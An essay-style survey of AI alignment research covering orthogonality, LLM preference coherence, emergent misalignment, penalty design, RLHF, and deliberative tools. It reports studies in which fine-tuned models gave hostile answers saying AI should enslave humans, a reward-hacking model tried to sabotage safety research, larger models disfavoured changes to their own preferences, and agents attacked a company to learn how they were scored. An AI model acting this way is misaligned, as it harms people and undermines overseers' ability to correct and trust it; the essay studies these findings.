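Francis Heylighen thinks the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models. His argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) begins with living things, which have to keep themselves going or die. Natural selection has given them ways of rejecting bad options before those options can kill them. For instance, an animal spits out a bitter berry without finding out whether it is poisonous. The bitter taste is both a prediction (the berry is likely to make the animal ill) and a value (the berry is something to avoid). Heylighen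 concludes that in animals, intelligence and values evolved together and can't be separated.

He then argues that any intelligence in the real world needs values to decide what is worth thinking about. Chess illustrates the problem. If a player has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, the number of possible games is

30^60 ≈ 4 × 10^88,

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Nobody could examine them all, and the real world offers far more possibilities than chess. An agent that tried to work out the effect of every option on the number of paperclips would never get round to making one. People avoid this difficulty because their many values direct their attention to a few options that seem sensible.

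On Heylighen's account, language models continue a text in a way that people would find plausible. A model asked to design an efficient paperclip factory will propose steel wire and machinery. Heylighen thinks it won't suggest using human flesh, because hardly anything in its training would make that a plausible next step. The model learned what is relevant and what is acceptable from the same texts.

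Heylighen is right that no agent can consider everything, but it doesn't follow that an agent with a single goal can't be intelligent. Chess programs learn which positions are promising and concentrate on those instead of examining 10^88 games, and they beat every human player with no aim except winning. A paperclip maker would need a sense of relevance, but it might learn in a similar way which plans are likely to produce paperclips.

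Evolved values also needn't be good. A wasp that lays its eggs in a living caterpillar has values that fit its way of life very well. Human texts include confessions, propaganda and crime novels as well as advice about kindness, so a model that learns from them also learns how cruel people think. Heylighen's argument gives some reason to expect a language model to behave decently by default, but how reliably it does so depends on the rest of its training.

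### How coherent language models' preferences are

Experiments on language models can show what current training methods tend to produce, but they can't rule out other kinds of agent. Even if every model so far had admirable aims, someone could still build one with terrible aims.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models have orderly preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They gave 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders, since a model might favour whichever option came first.

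Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, the researchers treated the utility of each outcome as varying around an average. Write μ for the average and σ² for the variance, which measures how much the utility varies. The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the function that gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a point. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or about 84% of the time. The researchers looked for the averages and variances that best fitted a model's answers, and then checked how well these predicted its other choices.

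The predictions were better for larger models, which also had fewer circular preferences. A model that chose by tossing a coin would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but for the largest models the figure was below 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

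Some of these orderly preferences were objectionable. Mazeika and colleagues estimated how a model traded one good against another by fitting a curve to its utility for different quantities of each. They found that OpenAI's GPT-4o would give up roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The researchers say the model may deny favouring one country over another if asked directly.

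More reassuringly, larger models were generally more opposed to outcomes in which an AI system gained power by coercion. But they were also less favourable to futures in which their own preferences had changed. This resembles Häggström's paperclip maker, which keeps its goal because changing it would lead to fewer paperclips, although the researchers don't claim that current models resist attempts to change them.

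The models' preferences also became more alike as the models grew. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because the models learned from much the same text, which would explain the similarity without assuming that intelligence leads to moral truth. The models also valued lives differently by nationality, which would be odd if they were discovering moral truth.

### What happens when the options change

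If a model has a stable preference, we should be able to predict its choices when the options change a little. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with outcomes from the earlier study. They used a language model to write three less desirable and three more desirable variations of each outcome. Together with the original, these formed a seven-step "ladder". A ladder about a medical treatment, for example, might run from briefly easing the symptoms to curing the disease. After people reviewed the ladders and another model checked them, 100 remained.

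The researchers then compared every step of every ladder with 30 fixed statements, asking each question 20 times. For example, a model should choose the cure over a new park at least as often as it chooses the treatment over the park. A model passes a test if the share of times it chooses the step over a given statement never falls going up the ladder. With 100 ladders and 30 statements, each model took 3,000 tests. The table shows what share of them three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed, with and without time to reason before answering.

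| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The full-sized model did worse than Mini in both conditions, and Nano with reasoning did better than either larger model without it. So within this family, coherence didn't simply increase with size, and reasoning made a large difference.

A model fails this strict test if it chooses the treatment in 10 of 20 trials at one step and 9 of 20 at the next, even if its share rises at every other step. But a model that never chooses any version of the treatment passes, because its share stays at zero. The percentages are therefore hard to interpret on their own, though they are still far from what chance would produce. If the seven shares were all different and in random order, they would rise at every step only once in 5,040 times (there are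 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 possible orders).

The two studies are compatible because a utility function can fit a model's choices among a fixed list of outcomes and still predict its choices poorly when someone rewords or improves one of those outcomes. Ajayi and colleagues want models to be coherent because people can't trust an agent whose choices they can't predict, but they add that the agent's values must also be reasonable. If GPT-4o became perfectly coherent by applying its exchange rates without exception, it would be easier to predict but would treat Americans worse.

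### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

A model might do harm because it pursues the wrong aim or because it doesn't steadily pursue any aim. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to find out which kind of failure is more common by giving models the same task many times. They divided each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. If the right answer to a sum is 10, a model that always outputs 13 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its squared error of 9 comes entirely from bias. A model that outputs 7 half the time and 13 the other half is right on average, so its average squared error of 9 comes entirely from variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for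 the first model and 1 for the second.

They measured this share for several models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, and the researchers usually took at least 30 samples of each. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions.

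This may be partly because models think longer about hard questions. To allow for this, the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more inconsistent, though about as accurate.

This may be compatible with the finding that reasoning makes preferences more coherent, because the two studies made different comparisons. Ajayi and colleagues compared models that could reason with models that couldn't, while Hägele and colleagues mainly compared long and short stretches of reasoning. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger budget for reasoning, the models' errors became somewhat more consistent.

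In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest questions, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a bad goal.

That prediction goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while both bias and variance fall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, and a larger one has 0.5 and 1.5. The share of variance rises from 40% to 75%, even though the larger model has less of both. The measure also depends on what counts as an outcome. A burglar who tries a different window every night behaves inconsistently if one records the windows, even though he is after the silver every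 time. The models in the study date from 2025, so newer ones may fail differently.

### How narrow training can change a model's aims

If the orthogonality thesis is right, training should be able to change a model's aims without making it stupid. Betley and colleagues came across an example, described in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and gets code with a security hole and no warning about it. On a selected set of questions about other topics, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, and sometimes said that AI systems should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions.

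When the researchers changed the examples so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the hostile answers disappeared, so the bad code alone wasn't enough to cause them. One explanation is that the model had learned from human writing what sort of character secretly harms people who ask for help, and the training made it act more like that character in general.

If so, Heylighen is right that a language model's knowledge is closely connected with values, but this is less reassuring than he suggests. The model had learned about villains as well as decent people, and a few thousand examples were enough to make it act like a villain. The result also suggests that designers can't change a language model's aims one at a time, because a model that learns one kind of bad behaviour may pick up others that people associate with it.

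Later experiments found similar effects with other kinds of training. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced these effects in much smaller models by training the models on bad medical advice. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere studied a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then behaved badly in other ways, including trying to sabotage AI safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but misbehaved much less in other ways.

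Outside such experiments, a system's aim is harder to identify. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the main aim of the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July seemed to be to understand how their evaluation was scored.

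## Setting the objective of an AI system

If intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims, the developers of an AI system have to choose its aim. The simplest way is to give the system a number to maximise, such as the benefit it expects from each plan. If some results are unacceptable, the developers can subtract points for them or forbid them. These two methods can lead the system to make different choices.

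### Penalties and constraints

Suppose a system has to decide how a hospital will use a new drug. Plan A has a benefit of 100 and a 2% risk of grave harm. Plan B has a benefit of 90 and a 0.1% risk. Plan C is not to use the drug, which has no benefit and no risk. If P is the penalty for grave harm, the expected scores are

A: 100 − 0.02P, B: 90 − 0.001P, C: 0.

| Setting | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
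| Penalty of 100 | 98 | 89.9 | 0 | A |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 80 | 89 | 0 | B |
| Penalty of 100,000 | −1,900 | −10 | 0 | C |
| Ban on any risk | forbidden | forbidden | 0 | C |
| Ban on risks above 1% | forbidden | 90 | 0 | B |

Plans A and B score the same when the penalty is about 526, and plans B and C score the same when it is 90,000. Whether the penalty should be above or below these values depends on how much benefit to some patients would justify grave harm to another. Arithmetic can't settle that, so the developers have to decide. They have already decided which harms count as grave and why plan B is worth 90.

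The penalty of 1,000 and the 1% limit both select plan B, but a large enough benefit can outweigh any fixed penalty for grave harm. If the benefits were ten times as large, A would be worth 1,000 and B 900. The penalty would reduce these scores to 980 and 899, so the system would choose A. The 1% limit would still rule A out.

A ban is therefore the closest formal counterpart to Weber's value rationality, since the system doesn't weigh what the ban forbids against anything else. It also has the same drawback, because a system that may not accept any risk will choose plan C however many patients the drug would have cured. In practice, such a system could recommend almost nothing, since even aspirin carries some risk.

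A limit of 1% avoids this, but small risks add up. If the system makes 100 separate decisions with a 0.1% risk each, the chance of at least one grave harm is

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%,

although every decision was well within the limit. The developers could limit the total risk for a year instead. The system might then refuse a patient in December a treatment that it would have recommended in January.

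Developers also have to decide whether to penalize the system only for harm it causes. If a hospital's system is penalized for any grave harm there, whoever causes it, it will accept a 2% risk of injuring a patient itself to remove a 5% risk that a surgeon will injure one. A ban on its own harmful acts would prevent this. Weber's readers face the same choice between refusing ever to kill and wanting a world without killing.

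*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) describes a distinction from philosophy between good and bad, which come in degrees, and right and wrong, which don't. In reinforcement learning, a penalty is a negative reward, so a developer who uses one to represent wrongdoing treats wrongdoing as a matter of degree. This suits side effects, which can be more or less serious, but it is a poor way to represent murder, since a plan that includes a murder doesn't become acceptable by scoring well on everything else.

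### Learning what people want

Developers of language models rarely set a numerical objective by hand. A common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, derives the objective from people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. The developers train a second model to predict these choices, then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

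In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined what alignment researchers mean by human values. They started from four influential papers, collected 576 others that cited them, and kept 94 for close reading. Most of the 94 didn't define values and used preferences instead. The sample ends in 2024 and favours highly cited papers, so it offers little evidence about the newest work.

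Smart and colleagues also summarise *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), in which Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise three assumptions behind this approach: that preferences adequately represent people's values, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that matching a system to preference data is a good way to make it safe. The second assumption is close to the desire-based theories that Parfit rejected.

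The first assumption is doubtful too. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that choices reflect addiction, fashion and social pressure as well as values. Suppose a woman watches short videos until two every morning and wishes she didn't. A system that learns only from her clicks will infer that she wants another video. Economists have tried to correct for this by leaving out choices that people make while addicted or badly informed. But they then need a view about which influences distort a choice, and the preferences themselves don't provide one.

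The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed a more careful way of using preferences. He thinks a machine should pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. Suppose a household robot has a plan for the garden. It assigns a 60% chance to its owner valuing the plan at 10 and a 40% chance to her valuing it at −10. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is

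0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

If it waits, and she switches it off whenever she dislikes the plan, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

So the robot has a reason to let her switch it off. It would lose that reason if it became certain that she liked the plan, because it would then gain nothing by waiting.

This improves on a fixed objective, but the robot is uncertain only about what its owner wants. If the nuclear madman owned it and made his wishes clear, it would have no reason to hesitate. Russell accepts that machines shouldn't be loyal to one person in this way, and a machine could count everyone's preferences instead. Sparks and Wright (2023), in *Human-centered AI*, reply that a whole society can prefer something bad. Slavery would be wrong even if everyone, including the slaves, thought it was permissible.

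Several imaginary cases show how Russell's model of people, which has been called economic, differs from one based on Aristotle. In one case, Sherlock is addicted to a drug. He judges that he should stop and has no overwhelming compulsion to continue, but he continues anyway. An assistant built on the economic model has to work out what he really prefers, and it might conclude that he prefers the drug and help him accept this. An assistant built on the Aristotelian model would infer from his judgement that his real aim is to stop, and would treat his drug use as weakness of will.

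A defender of the economic model could say that Sherlock has a second-order preference not to want the drug. But the assistant could make his preferences consistent either by helping him stop wanting the drug or by helping him stop minding that he wants it. Consistency gives no reason to prefer the first, just as Jo can satisfy a wide-scope requirement by fetching the cleaver as well as by giving up the murder.

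Ebenezer's case is harder. He cares about money more than his friends, his health and everything else, and he is perfectly consistent. On the Aristotelian model, his true aim is the right amount of money for a good life, although he would deny this. Sparks and Wright admit that it seems odd to credit him with an aim he rejects. They suggest that Ebenezer may have the final say about what his aims are, but not about which of them the assistant must help with.

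That works better for refusing to help Ebenezer than for steering him elsewhere. If an assistant declines to help him cheat his business partner, he can still run his own life. If it quietly books him a holiday with his family because this would be good for him, it has taken over a decision that was his. The assistant might also be wrong about what is good for him, and Ebenezer would have less chance to correct it.

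### Representing reasons

*Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (Wright and Sparks, 2023) argues that machines should respond to normative reasons for having one end rather than another. A sound aim would then be one that the machine had good reason to adopt, whether or not its owner wanted it. Wright and Sparks think this would also explain why a machine should be uncertain, since it could be wrong about what is worth doing as well as about what people want. They add that a machine that ignores such reasons isn't really intelligent, but this only changes what we call the machine. They haven't built or tested anything.

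One advantage of representing a system's reasons is that people can see when it does the right thing for an irrelevant reason. In an example from Knoks and Slavkovik, someone donates to Doctors Without Borders because most doctors have brown eyes. The money does as much good as anyone else's, but nobody should expect the donor to choose well next time. Likewise, if the only available explanation for a system's choice is that it maximised its reward, people can't tell how it will behave in a new situation.

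Edelman and colleagues want what they call thick models of value, which record what a value is for and how it relates to others. A preference ranking can record that a man puts honesty above tact, but not that he cares about honesty because it lets people trust each other. One of their examples is a method that Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues developed, in which a language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks people what they would pay attention to in choosing their words, and they may mention whether the words are kind or supportive. People who state a preference instead tend to disagree about whether she should have an abortion, and those who state a principle may offer a slogan such as "pro-life".

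This could reveal agreement that slogans hide, but people who agree that an answer should be kind may still disagree about which answer is kind. The format also doesn't guarantee a sound aim. The method counts something as a value if people use it in choosing and don't care about it merely as a means. Caligula pays close attention to how much his victims suffer, and not as a means to anything else. The developers need a further test to exclude his aim. Edelman and colleagues mention several, such as whether he could justify it to other people, and each test brings in a view about what matters. They describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

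Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, have a more detailed design. GRACE has three parts:

- The Moral Module uses explicit rules about reasons to work out which kinds of action are permissible.
- The Decision-Making Module, which can be almost any existing AI agent, picks the most effective act of a permissible kind.
- The Guard checks the act and blocks it if it isn't of a permissible kind.

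Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an AI therapist. Its Moral Module starts with two rules: the sensitivity of information is a reason to protect it, and a patient's wish is a reason to follow it. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The module classifies his location as sensitive, so the therapist protects it and does nothing else. A human overseer objects that the therapist should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. The module then adds foreseeable harm as a new reason to report danger and ranks it above privacy.

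The patient then sends the same message with a request not to intervene. The module now has reasons both to report the danger and to respect his wish, but no rule for which takes priority, so it treats both acts as permissible and leaves the choice to the Decision-Making Module. That module may consider how likely the patient is to hurt himself, but also which act best serves its goal as a therapist. If it decides to phone for help, the Guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service.

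GRACE's great strength is that the overseer can see which reason was missing and add it. With a language model that has a single set of learned weights, she would have to retrain the model without knowing whether that would fix the problem. But she corrected the therapist only after it had failed a patient, and the component designed to choose means had to decide the most difficult moral question in the example. The rules also work only if the system recognises when they apply. For example, a patient who gives away his houseplants and thanks the therapist for everything may be signalling that he plans to kill himself, without mentioning harm.

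Jahn and colleagues cite two small implementations, one with reinforcement learning and one with language models, as evidence that the idea is feasible. They still plan to measure how reliably the full system follows its reasons, how much effectiveness it loses, and how well it learns from real overseers.

The philosopher Ruth Chang would give the choice about the patient's request to a person. She argued in "The Possibility of Parity" (2002) that two options can be on a par, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Ines's jobs in Lisbon and Oslo might be an example. Chang has since proposed that AI systems should recognise such choices and pass them to people, who can commit to one option. This wouldn't work for decisions the system has to make in a fraction of a second, and a busy overseer might approve whatever appears first on the screen.

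Chang also objects to replacing a value with something easier to measure. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that an American algorithm for identifying patients who needed extra care used medical costs as a measure of illness. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Chang wants systems to work directly with information about values. For her, a sound aim would be the value itself, such as caring for the sickest patients, which no single measurement could represent in every situation. Her proposal is a framework, and nobody has yet shown that a machine can follow such an aim without relying on measurements.

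### Practices in place of goals

GRACE separates choosing means from judging what is permissible. The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* rejects this kind of separation. It argues that rational people take part in practices, such as mathematics or friendship, and try to act well by the standards of the practice, rather than treating everything as a means to some final goal.

The essay draws on the mathematician Terence Tao, who lists many qualities that good mathematics may have, such as elegance and rigour, and adds that the best work belongs to a larger story and leads to more good work. The essay takes this to mean that a good proof is valuable both in itself and as a means to future proofs. It compares the proof's contribution to mathematics to a note's contribution to a melody. A mathematician promotes good mathematics by doing it, and the essay calls this pattern "promote x x-ingly".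 According to the essay, romance and kindness follow it too.

This would matter for safety if it changed what a system counted as a way of succeeding. A system with the goal of proving as many theorems as possible has a reason to seize every computer it can reach. A system devoted to mathematical practice might not, because seizing computers isn't a way of doing mathematics well. The essay acknowledges that the limits of a practice are hard to define, since mathematicians also need offices and salaries. It proposes separate supporting practices for such needs, much as a couples' therapist supports a relationship without being part of it. A supporting system might still harm outsiders to help the people it serves, so the essay adds virtues such as kindness, which would apply to everything the system did.

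Many human activities seem to work this way. People who make friends purely as a means to happiness often end up with neither friends nor happiness. But good and bad practices can both follow this pattern. In a blood feud, each family defends its honour by killing, and each killing gives the other family an occasion to do the same. The participants may be brave and skilful, and the feud can sustain itself for generations. A developer would still need some other reason to choose kindness over feuding. The essay discusses how reinforcement learning might produce systems of this kind, but reports no experiment.

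### Written principles

The designs that companies use rely heavily on written instructions. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a language model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles, and the developers then train it on the results. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Edelman and colleagues classify both as "values as text" because both approaches state values in ordinary language and rely on the model to interpret them.

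Anyone can read and object to an objective written as text, and a company can revise it more easily than a utility function. The text can also give the reasons for a sound aim alongside the aim itself. But a sentence can be read in several ways. One principle that members of the public contributed to such a document was "The AI should be fun." Similarly, if the principle is "be helpful" and a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the model could give her the answers so that she passes, refuse so that she learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. Edelman and colleagues complain that nothing in the text determines which of these counts as helpful.

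Developers can reduce this uncertainty with a rule, such as "never give answers to exam questions". A rule is easier to check, but this one would also apply to a teacher who needs an answer key. A broader aim, such as "help people learn", allows for the teacher, but a student may exploit it by pretending to be one. A written statement therefore has to set rules for some things and leave others to judgement. Rules make most sense where a mistake would be disastrous and honest exceptions are rare, as with instructions for making a nerve agent. A ban in such cases also prevents a persuasive user from arguing the model into an exception.

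Edelman and colleagues think that adding rules after each failure makes a model's behaviour hard to predict, because "be safe" may conflict with "be helpful" in ways nobody foresaw. They contrast this with law, which has courts, precedents and established ways of reading a statute. The contrast suggests that a company could keep its written principles but also publish decided cases, state which principles take priority, and let outsiders appeal against an interpretation. This would help people judge whether the model had interpreted a principle correctly, though a model that can recite a principle may still, like Carroll's Tortoise, fail to act on it.

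People have to test whether a model follows its principles. Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company claimed that Constitutional AI aligns the models with human values. They also report that nobody had independently evaluated that claim.

### The Habermas Machine

Companies could also ask people to work out the principles together. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a system, built mainly at Google DeepMind, that helps groups agree on a statement about a political question. They named it the Habermas Machine. It works as follows:

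1. Each member of a group, usually of five, privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates.
4. The system treats these predictions as votes and picks the winners of the simulated election.
5. The members rank the statements they receive and privately criticise the one that comes top.
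6. The system uses their criticisms to write revised statements, and the members rank those.

More than 5,700 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments. In one experiment, a member of each of 75 six-person groups acted as mediator and wrote a statement to compare with the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training and could earn a generous bonus, but they were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show that the machine is better than a professional. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging about 126 words to the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

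A separate group of 155 people judged the machine's statements clearer and more informative, which counts against the suspicion that the machine won agreement by being vague. The group found no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred it just because they had put more work into it, so another experiment included some revised statements from a version of the machine that hadn't been given the criticisms. Groups ranked the statements higher when the machine had been given the criticisms.

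Tessler and colleagues also measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's. If 80% of a group agree that taxes are too high and 20% disagree, the group scores 60 points. Agreement rose after people used the machine, but not when they exchanged opinions with each other. The researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the population, and report that bias in the machine didn't explain the changes in people's views.

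A later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, says the simulated election contributed most to people's approval. It notes that the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to the size of each group, while the revised ones gave minorities more weight. Developers could adjust this by counting the predicted votes differently, so even a system for finding agreement contains a value judgement about whose agreement matters. The essay also warns that the model may be worse at predicting the views of people who don't write standard English, who would then have less influence without knowing it.

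The machine meets some of Habermas's conditions better than most meetings do. Nobody can shout anyone down, everyone has the same five minutes to write an opinion, and a shy participant doesn't have to contradict a neighbour in public. But the participants never answer each other. They can criticise the group's statement, but they can't ask one another why they believe what they do, or change their minds because of a reply. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, makes a related call for AI to support the human and relational side of deliberation.

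The machine also selects the statement it predicts people will approve of most, whatever their reasons. Habermas's test requires everyone's agreement, but a ranked vote can produce a winner that one member rejects. All the participants were adults, so no 16-year-olds took part in discussing whether people their age should vote. The experiment is good evidence that AI can help people find statements they agree on, but the participants would have to argue about whether those statements deserve agreement.

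### Who sets the objective

In "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'" (1968), Habermas criticised governments for treating political questions as technical ones, which leaves citizens with nothing to discuss. Someone who knows his work might object that it was never about what a machine should optimise, and that engineers who look for a better objective may repeat the governments' mistake. On this reading, the public should first ask who decided to build the system, who gains from it and who can refuse it.

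People can apply Habermas's validity claims to what companies tell them about AI. Suppose the head of an AI company warns that the technology could wipe out humanity and asks for public money for safety research. Listeners can ask whether the warning is true, whether she means it, and whether it is right for her company to set the terms of the debate. These questions need separate answers, because her company might profit from a true warning and she might sincerely believe a false one. Doubts about her motives are a reason to check the warning, but they don't show that it is false.

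Edelman and colleagues accept much of this objection. They argue that a system can do exactly what its owner intends and still do harm, because the owner's goals conflict with other people's. For example, a user wants to feel close to her friends. The platform counts this as daily active users, the advertisers count it as views, and the investors see only quarterly revenue. A better model of her values won't help if the company earns more by ignoring it. Edelman and colleagues therefore want to change institutions along with AI systems.

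Even when the right people are in charge, somebody still has to choose the objective. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* describes how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys. In the early 2000s, the rules took into account how long patients had waited and how many extra years of life a transplant would probably give them. Critics asked whether this was unfair to old people and whether it ignored how urgently some patients needed a kidney. Patients, doctors and others took part in public consultations, and after many rounds of comments officials adopted an algorithm that weighs ten factors. Doctors and patient groups widely praised the result, but the process took 20 years.

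AI mediation might speed up such consultations, particularly when thousands of people want to comment, but it wouldn't by itself turn their agreement into an objective. A group might agree that both urgency and waiting time matter, but someone would still have to decide how many months of waiting should count as much as a given risk of dying this year.
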